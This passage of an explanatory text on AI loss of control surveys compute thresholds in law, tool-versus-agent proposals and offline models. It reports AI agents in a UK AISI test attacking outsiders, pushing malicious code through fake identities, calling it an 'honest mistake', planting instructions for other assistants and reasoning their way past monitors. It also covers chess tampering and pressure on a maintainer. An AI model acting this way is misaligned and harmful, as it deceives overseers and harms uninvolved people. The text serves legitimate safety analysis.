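Scale still mattered a great deal once the training data was broad. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same mix of text. The second largest, with 13 billion, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and harder arithmetic less than 10% of the time. The largest used 14 times as much compute to train. That increase is close to the one between AlphaGo Zero's two runs, but here the extra compute brought usable arithmetic as well as better performance on tasks the smaller model could already do.

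*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion in which researchers found it remarkable that such abilities came simply from enlarging the model and its training data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collects more examples. GPT-3 failed the test of word meanings, but Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, did better than chance.

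Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get five digits right to receive any credit. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it will answer correctly in 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of cases. At 90% per digit, it will answer correctly in 59% of cases, so the score can jump even though the underlying skill may have improved steadily.

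That is a good reason not to treat every jump as mysterious. It is less reassuring about control, because anyone asking whether a model can break into a computer cares whether it can complete the whole task. Brown and colleagues could predict the model's average error on new text quite well from its compute, but that average did not indicate which tasks the model would soon be able to do.

### Compute as a measure of danger

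In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI described the compute used to train a single model as the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. AlphaGo Zero used the most compute of any model on its chart. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found that the first two models above 10²³ FLOP both played Go, and that no language model reached that scale until 2020. A law based only on that threshold would at first have covered only Go programs. By 2024, 69 of the 81 known models above it were language models, so compute had become a better sign of generality, mainly because companies had changed what they used it for.

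Training compute has become a worse sign of ability. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, released in 2024, used 3.34 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as GPT-3, but had only 3 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. It scored about 66% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, compared with GPT-3's 44%. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements behind two newer models. About half would have been possible even if a law had limited researchers to the compute used for GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. Limits on compute alone would therefore probably not stop small models from improving.

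DeepSeek's R1 is a more worrying example because it tampered with its chess games despite its modest training compute. Its base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which the formula puts at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The further training that produced R1 probably didn't bring the total near 10²⁵. Training compute also doesn't account for how long a model works on a problem after its release, which can greatly affect what it achieves.

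Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer among the most capable and misses new ones that achieve more with less compute. Rahman and colleagues suggest raising thresholds to keep them focused on the leading models, but higher thresholds would miss even more of the efficient ones. Compute works better for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. It is still useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can test the model yet.

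### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The draft had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP.

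According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes 10²³ FLOP. By the formula used for GPT-3, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that figure. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts examined eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

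A model below the compute figure may still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well, and one above it may fall outside the definition if it does not. The guidelines exclude, for example, models built only to transcribe speech, sharpen images, forecast weather or play games. The generality test is needed because a speech transcriber produces text and may exceed the compute figure, but can do only one job. AlphaGo Zero would be excluded before generality was considered, because its output is Go moves.

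Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission takes to include risks from loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

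This is a sensible way to use an imperfect measure, though much depends on whether the Commission notices a capable model below the threshold. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI's best estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the 90% confidence interval starts at 8.2 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by 2025, so the threshold no longer picks out only a few exceptional systems.

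The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A narrow system that is not covered by the rules for general-purpose models may still be subject to others, because the Act separately regulates high-risk uses, such as safety components in critical infrastructure. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would include many drones that can finish an attack without a radio link.

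### California and the US Senate

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a much higher compute threshold. It covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 320 times as many as GPT-3, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The model must also have been trained on a broad dataset, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. AlphaGo Zero would not meet these requirements however much compute it used.

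The law places its most demanding duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury.

The Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define an advanced AI system. It has no generality test, so it would cover a sufficiently large Go program but not a household robot below that threshold.

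| Rule | Training compute | Test of generality |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | Generates language, images or video, and performs a wide range of tasks |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption | Must already be general-purpose |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Broad training data, general output and many possible tasks |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ operations | None |

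These compute figures don't measure autonomy. A model that answers questions can be trained with as much compute as one that runs a company's computers, but the second has far more opportunity to cause a loss of control.

### Proposals to keep tools and restrict agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, would make autonomy part of the test. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems weak in all three would face no special rules, and the requirements would grow with each one in which a system was strong. A system strong in all three would need approval before training and a convincing demonstration of safety before release.

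He would also prohibit, at least for now, any model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or running at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Companies could still build powerful tools, including specialised ones for science and medicine.

Aguirre's three properties fit the earlier cases fairly well. Deep Blue was highly capable at one task, and GPT-3 was general but had little autonomy. The scheme works less well for simple machines with dangerous powers. The 737 MAX's flight software had little intelligence or generality, so it would need separate safety rules of the kind aviation already has. The fixed cap would also soon be outdated. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At fourfold annual growth, a rate Rahman and colleagues considered, the largest training run would have passed the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within about seven months.

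In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors propose keeping generality and removing agency. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that might account for the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. As an invented example, suppose a theory with a 70% probability gives a drug a 10% chance of causing harm, and a theory with a 30% probability gives it a 60% chance. The system would report a 25% chance of harm (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6).

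Such a system could help scientists choose experiments, or act as a guardrail by blocking another AI system's action whenever the estimated chance of harm exceeded a limit. Its general knowledge would include off switches, as that of Omohundro's chess robot did, but unlike the robot, it would have no goal that staying on could help achieve. Keeping it free of goals would be difficult, because a short program could turn it into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result back to it.

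### Whether tools stay tools

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would have strong reasons to build such combinations. His economic argument is that a person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a competitor who lets the system act directly will be faster and cheaper, especially in work such as trading, where delays cost money. His technical argument is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to calculate, which data to collect and which experiments to try.

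AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for the technical argument. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it picked moves without searching. With a search that chose which lines of play to examine, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero also produced its own training data by choosing its moves in practice games.

But all these choices stayed within Go, and they did not make the program harder to switch off. A system can direct its own calculations without an email account or a company's passwords. Gwern's technical argument therefore gives developers a reason to build systems that plan, but not necessarily to give those systems power over the outside world. His economic argument is a reason to give them that power, and the spread of language-model agents since he wrote supports it. A law that permits tools would have to restrict what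 customers connect to them as well as what developers sell.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could obtain very advanced abilities from many specialised services without building one general agent. One service might design a chip, another test the design and a third look for security flaws. Even AI research could work this way, with services that develop better services. Each would have a limited task, budget and deadline, so gaining more power would do little to help it complete the task.

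Drexler's argument usefully corrects the idea that advanced AI must have a single long-term goal. Customers usually want a job done, and a system that pursues projects of its own is a worse product. He was less successful at predicting where the services would come from, since companies now often build many of them on the same general-purpose model. Limits on a service's budget and permissions can still help, but the underlying model may contain far more knowledge than the service needs.

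Limited services can also behave like an agent when people connect them. If one plans a task, another writes the code and a third runs it, the combined system may act without anyone checking the steps between. The safety analysis by Barrett and colleagues points to the same problem. Drexler's approach would work best if people kept control of the connections as well as the services.

### Narrow models that can design poisons

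Permitting narrow tools still leaves the danger of misuse, which has little to do with loss of control. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with software their company used to invent possible medicines. The software normally rewarded molecules for useful effects and penalised them for predicted toxicity. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules it predicted would be even more toxic.

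The change closely resembles the reversed sign in Samuel's give-away checkers. The software was narrow and ran on the company's own server. It had no representation of its operators and did not resist correction. Someone with bad intentions could have kept full control of it, so any harm would have been misuse.

The experiment shows that a model can count as narrow and still be dangerous in the wrong hands. A model that designs molecules does not meet the European Commission's usual criterion for a general-purpose model, because it produces neither language nor images, and it can be much too small for California's law to cover. However, the researchers made none of the molecules, the predictions could be wrong, and anyone wanting to use them would still need ingredients, equipment and skill.

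A US executive order of October 2023 tried to deal with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A lower threshold makes sense where a narrow subject is especially dangerous, but it would still miss software as small as the program Urbina and colleagues used.

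Another option is to check what people try to make. Companies that manufacture DNA to order commonly compare customers' requests with known dangerous sequences. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer. Some screening programs missed many of the new versions. Updates greatly improved detection, but the programs still missed about 3% of the sequences that seemed most likely to work. This screening applies equally to designs from a narrow model, a general model or a human chemist.

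## General models with and without a network

The laws on training compute apply mainly to the companies that develop models. They do much less to control a model once its developer has published the parameters, because anyone can then download it and run it on a machine with no network connection. Such a copy is both general and offline, a combination that none of the earlier cases had. Many of the most capable models, by contrast, work as agents with open network access. Comparing the two shows what a network connection adds to a system that already has broad knowledge.

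### General models on disconnected machines

To run quickly, a model's parameters have to fit into a machine's memory:

memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters of 16 bits each, would need about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than any laptop has. Developers have since found that about four bits per parameter often work nearly as well. Small models have also improved greatly. Qwen2.5-3B, which beat GPT-3 on questions from many academic subjects, needs about 1.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on a phone. The two smallest versions of Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, can run on a phone without a connection and accept pictures and speech as well as text.

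Laptops can run larger models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, has 21 billion parameters and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. According to OpenAI, it performed about as well on common tests as o3-mini, which the company had released six months earlier and offered only through its own servers. Robots can run general-purpose models too. In June 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs entirely on the robot. It follows spoken-language instructions to do jobs such as folding clothes and unzipping bags, and can learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations.

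In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. That October, it estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged the best models by about three months on average. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the real gap is probably larger. Even so, someone with no network connection can now use a general-purpose model that would have been among the best in the world not long ago.

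An offline system is therefore no longer necessarily narrow. Unlike Deep Blue, a language model on a disconnected laptop contains general knowledge about off switches, networks and people. It lacks only a way to act on that knowledge, since it produces text for one person, who can turn off the laptop.

### What the developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests, suspend an account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's disconnected machine. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, one of the models that tampered with a chess game they were losing. If researchers find a serious flaw in such a model, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it. The maker of the first Roomba had the same limitation, but it mattered less because a faulty Roomba could only clean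 badly.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before publishing it. In October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed this approach for open-weight protein models. Filtering the training data worked well and left other abilities mostly intact, but the protection might not survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on data they choose.

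Most of this danger is misuse, because the person running the copy remains in control of it. Society as a whole has less control, since no one can stop every copy. A model on a laptop also stays offline only as long as the owner chooses. The owner can connect the laptop to the internet in seconds and install software that lets the model use a browser and an email account, which turns it from an adviser into an agent without changing its parameters.

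### What open network access supplies

A network connection gives a general-purpose system access to computers, money, people and storage, none of which would have been useful to Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

Computers are easy to rent by the hour, and the customer rarely has to appear in person, but a large model needs a lot of them. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of some of the biggest open-weight models, takes up a terabyte at eight bits per parameter. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours, and the receiving end would need specialised chips with a terabyte of fast memory to run it. The Morris worm, by contrast, needed only an ordinary computer of the right type.

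Money can come from work, fraud or gifts. In July 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on Twitter and had asked for funds. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, was supervising the account, so the chatbot was hardly independent, but the gift shows that some people will give a chatbot money if it asks.

People can be pressured or paid to do things that software cannot. Anthropic describes an incident at matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected a code change from an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its user's tools and accounts. The agent then tried to pressure him into reversing the decision by publishing a personal attack on him, which required only a place to publish it.

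Storage outside the original machine lets something outlast the process that created it. This could be a complete copy of the model, or a note, password or account that a later agent can use. The smaller items are much easier to leave behind than a terabyte of parameters.

### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise in which each had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran the exercise 122 times on two simulated networks. The institute left the internet open and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity, because it wanted to measure what the models could do for a capable attacker. The agents used the internet connection the institute had given them, and none tried to break out of the virtual machines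 that separated them from its other systems.

In 10 of the runs, the institute counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly lie between about 11% and 35%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

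In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used several false identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. A member of the public suspected the code and examined it in a safe environment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 passed the problem off as an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. It stopped only when the run reached its text limit. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the institute found no resulting harm.

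The institute says the agents did this because they were trying to complete the exercise. The exercise was hard, and mistakes in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 runs with faulty instructions, Mythos 5 attacked a part of the network that the instructions had placed off limits. But agents also went after outsiders in some runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody had explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone, because the institute assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told.

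Other incidents that summer had different causes. Anthropic found four in which Claude was told during an outside partner's tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face got around restrictions that were in place. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to lumping these cases together, but he thought they had one failure in common: "You just don't test without monitoring." He is right that deliberate access, accidental access and a breach call for different repairs, but the difference doesn't matter to a software maintainer who receives the malicious code.

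### Replaying the incident without the internet

To find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, the institute then reconstructed the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Agents on long tasks accumulate more text than a model can process at once, so their software periodically replaces that text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added facts to it and let the model continue.

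Some of the additions stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 additions, Mythos 5 still went on with the attack every time. But when the researchers stopped and asked it directly about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to answer more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that this would do harm. Asking a model about a situation is therefore a poor test of how it will act in the middle of a long task.

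Mythos 5's stated reasons were often bad. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the software project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI system planted for the exercise. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they did not have enough information about Mythos 5's training to confirm this. The term describes a bias in the model's text and does not imply that the model has feelings.

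The bias makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for bad intentions may instead find a statement that no real people are involved. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's own monitors would probably have missed a separate Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

The researchers also built 100 new simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they looked at the main reason it gave.

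| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
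| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was wrong or out of bounds, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties, so a more skilled model like GPT-5.5 might not have stopped.

These simulations also come close to isolating the network's contribution. Mythos 5 had a real connection in July and none in the simulations. It attempted the same kind of attack in both, but in the simulations there was no maintainer to receive the code. In this case, the attempt seems to have come from the model and the task, and the connection seems to have determined who could get hurt.

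### Whether newer models are safer

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models were more cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The newer models mentioned this much more often. A model that behaves well because it identifies a safety test may behave differently when nothing looks like a test.

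Recognising a simulation can also inflate the result. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that its tools' responses were fabricated. It might have attacked less if it had treated the targets as real, so 32% could be an overestimate. UK AISI still counts the attacks as violations, because even within the simulation the targets were outside the task. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models have not improved in every respect.

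### How strong the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review published in October 2026, offers a way to judge such experiments. It rates 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. Each study was rated on whether its test measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. Three authors scored every study separately and settled differences by majority vote.

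They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The authors called autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies of it had opposite results. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The authors also think that researchers tend to notice striking results more than null ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

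Unlike those studies, the July incident involved the real internet and real people. But it covers only a small number of runs of one exercise, with the usual filters off, and the task was to break into something. The 100 simulated exercises give much better comparisons between models, but they are artificial, like the earlier studies. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about tasks other than hacking.

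The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and part of it already looks dated. It judged situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise its own circumstances, "weakly implausible", but in the institute's later tests several models often correctly identified the purpose of the exercise. The review had warned that evidence would lag behind the models. It also notes that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities could cause the harm it is meant to measure, a limit that better methods may not remove.

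### Whether a system can be both sealed and useful

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that keeping capable systems off the network, the obvious response to the July incident, cannot work for a machine much more intelligent than people. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that a computer buried under metres of concrete, with nobody allowed near it, would be safe, but argue that it would be useless. People want such a machine to cure diseases and invent technology, and it could do harm through anything it produces that can change the world.

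They imagine that the machine may speak only to one trusted person, Alice. For it to give her technology that no human could have devised, she would have to carry out steps she does not understand, and the machine would then be acting through her. Their argument does not require the machine to talk her into breaking the rules, though they think a sufficiently intelligent one could. Yudkowsky once played a confined AI in a private chat and persuaded the other player to let him out, but this anecdote doesn't show how often such persuasion would work. Isolation might also fail through a channel that nobody had listed, as in Layzell's experiment, where a circuit picked up radio signals.

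AI outputs vary widely in how much harm they can do and how easily people can check them. A chess move has no effect outside the game. A small, well-understood program can check every step of a mathematical proof, even one thousands of lines long, so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote it. A sealed machine that produced only such proofs would still be quite useful. A new drug design is much harder to check, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no inspection could guarantee that a vastly superior designer had added nothing harmful. Their argument is therefore strong for inventions that people cannot understand but weak for results they can verify independently.

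Monitoring is a partial remedy. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model might deliberately write harmful code, and had a weaker but more trusted model pick out suspicious code for people to inspect. Such checks are more useful when a system needs to make many harmful attempts. If inspectors catch each attempt 20% of the time, a single attempt gets through 80% of the time, but ten in a row all get through only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Checks like this can expose a persistent attacker, such as Mythos 5 in July, but they give little protection if one success would be catastrophic.

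Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that the debate hardly matters, because developers connect their systems to the internet anyway, for commercial reasons much like those Gwern gave for building agents. This claim has been largely right so far. Even a government institute set up to find dangers left internet access on by default in its hacking tests.

Institutions can also change course. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing about two months later, with tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned exercises. This was easier for a testing body than it would be for a company whose customers pay for connected agents, but it shows that the authors' short answer to their own question, "They won't", is too sweeping.

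### Managing powers and permissions

If complete isolation is impractical, developers and their customers can still limit what each system may access and do. Stix and colleagues base their recommendations on such limits because nobody yet understands well enough how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, whereas people can already examine the setting in which they use a system and the powers they give it.

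Their framework has three parts. The deployment context is the job and its surroundings. The first step is to decide whether this context is high-stakes, as in a power grid or a military system, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. Affordances are the resources through which a system could affect the world. For each one, somebody should ask whether the task needs it and list everything it makes possible. Permissions are what the system may do with those resources. They should be the minimum the task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. For instance, an AI office assistant might be allowed to read a calendar and draft messages but not send them.

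The July test shows how the framework would work. The institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. A list of what else that access allowed would have included contact with strangers. A connection to only an approved store of tools would probably have been enough, and the agents could not then have taken the 19 actions against outsiders in the way they did.

The test also reveals a weakness in how people commonly set permissions. The limits of the exercise were written only in the instructions, while the connection reached the whole internet, so the limits depended on the model's compliance. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

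Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that discussions of AI risk focus too much on how intelligent systems will become, when what matters is how much power people give them. More capable systems do not automatically gain power, because organisations usually give a new system important work only after it has proved reliable on less important work. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar engineering measures, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege. They also want societies to become more resilient, so that a failure does less damage wherever it starts.

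This position has held up well for simple machines. The 737 MAX's flight software caused a disaster without being very intelligent, and giving it less control over the tail would have helped. The position also doesn't require settling how capable future systems will be.

Gradual trust works only if good conduct on small jobs predicts good conduct on large ones, but a model that recognises tests can pass them all and still behave differently once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor are aware of this possibility and treat it as an engineering problem, but the institute has not solved it for its own tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main form of control, and that developers should release models in stages, monitor them in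 use and require fresh authorisation at intervals. Requiring fresh authorisation is much safer than relying on somebody to remember to withdraw permission.

People may also fail to keep the systems' powers small. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to increase those powers, and warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be a harmful goal or an ordinary malfunction, so even perfectly aligned models would not remove the danger. They think it highly unlikely that society would avoid such a threat indefinitely. Their framework is thus a way to reduce the danger and gain time, and they don't present it as a permanent solution. It also does little to restrict downloaded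 models, because whoever runs them sets their permissions.

### Pulling the plug

Some people find all of this overcomplicated because they think a program without a body can always be switched off. Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND provide a careful basis for this view in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examines whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. They could not rule it out but thought it would be extremely difficult. Among other things, an AI system would need to control important physical systems and keep running without people to maintain it. People currently provide the specialised chips, electricity, cooling and repairs that large models depend on, so until that changes, a system that harmed those people would also harm itself.

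The July incident partly supports this. The institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its first alert. Mythos 5 had done nothing to prevent the shutdown, which did not require its cooperation.

The off switch worked, but the activity had begun on 25 July and the alert came on the 28th, so for up to three days nobody knew there was a reason to use it, much as Wiener had feared. The alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had nothing that monitored the exercise as it ran. In several cases, the institute says, the difference between failure and success was narrow and depended on an attentive person.

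Switching off the agents also did not remove what they had left on the internet. The institute had to work with GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, to clean it up and notify the people involved. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have spread to everyone who used the software, and ending the run would not have undone that. A connected program also has some physical reach, because it can get people to act for it by asking, paying or deceiving them.

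An AI system is hardest to shut down once there are many copies of it. In a later paper for RAND, Vermeer considered what governments could do about an uncontrolled system that had already spread around the world. The options included shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, and releasing other programs to hunt the system down. All of them would be costly or might not work, and some would do enormous harm themselves. The evidence on autonomous replication is mixed, and there is no good reason to think that current systems could spread this way on their own. People already share copies of open-weight models, though a copy does nothing until somebody runs it.

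The argument for unplugging applies mainly to software that cannot act physically, and much less to a general model inside a machine that moves. A household robot that runs its model on board will keep working when its network connection is cut, but anyone in the room may be able to switch it off. If a weapon loses its radio link, the only people close enough to switch it off may be its targets.
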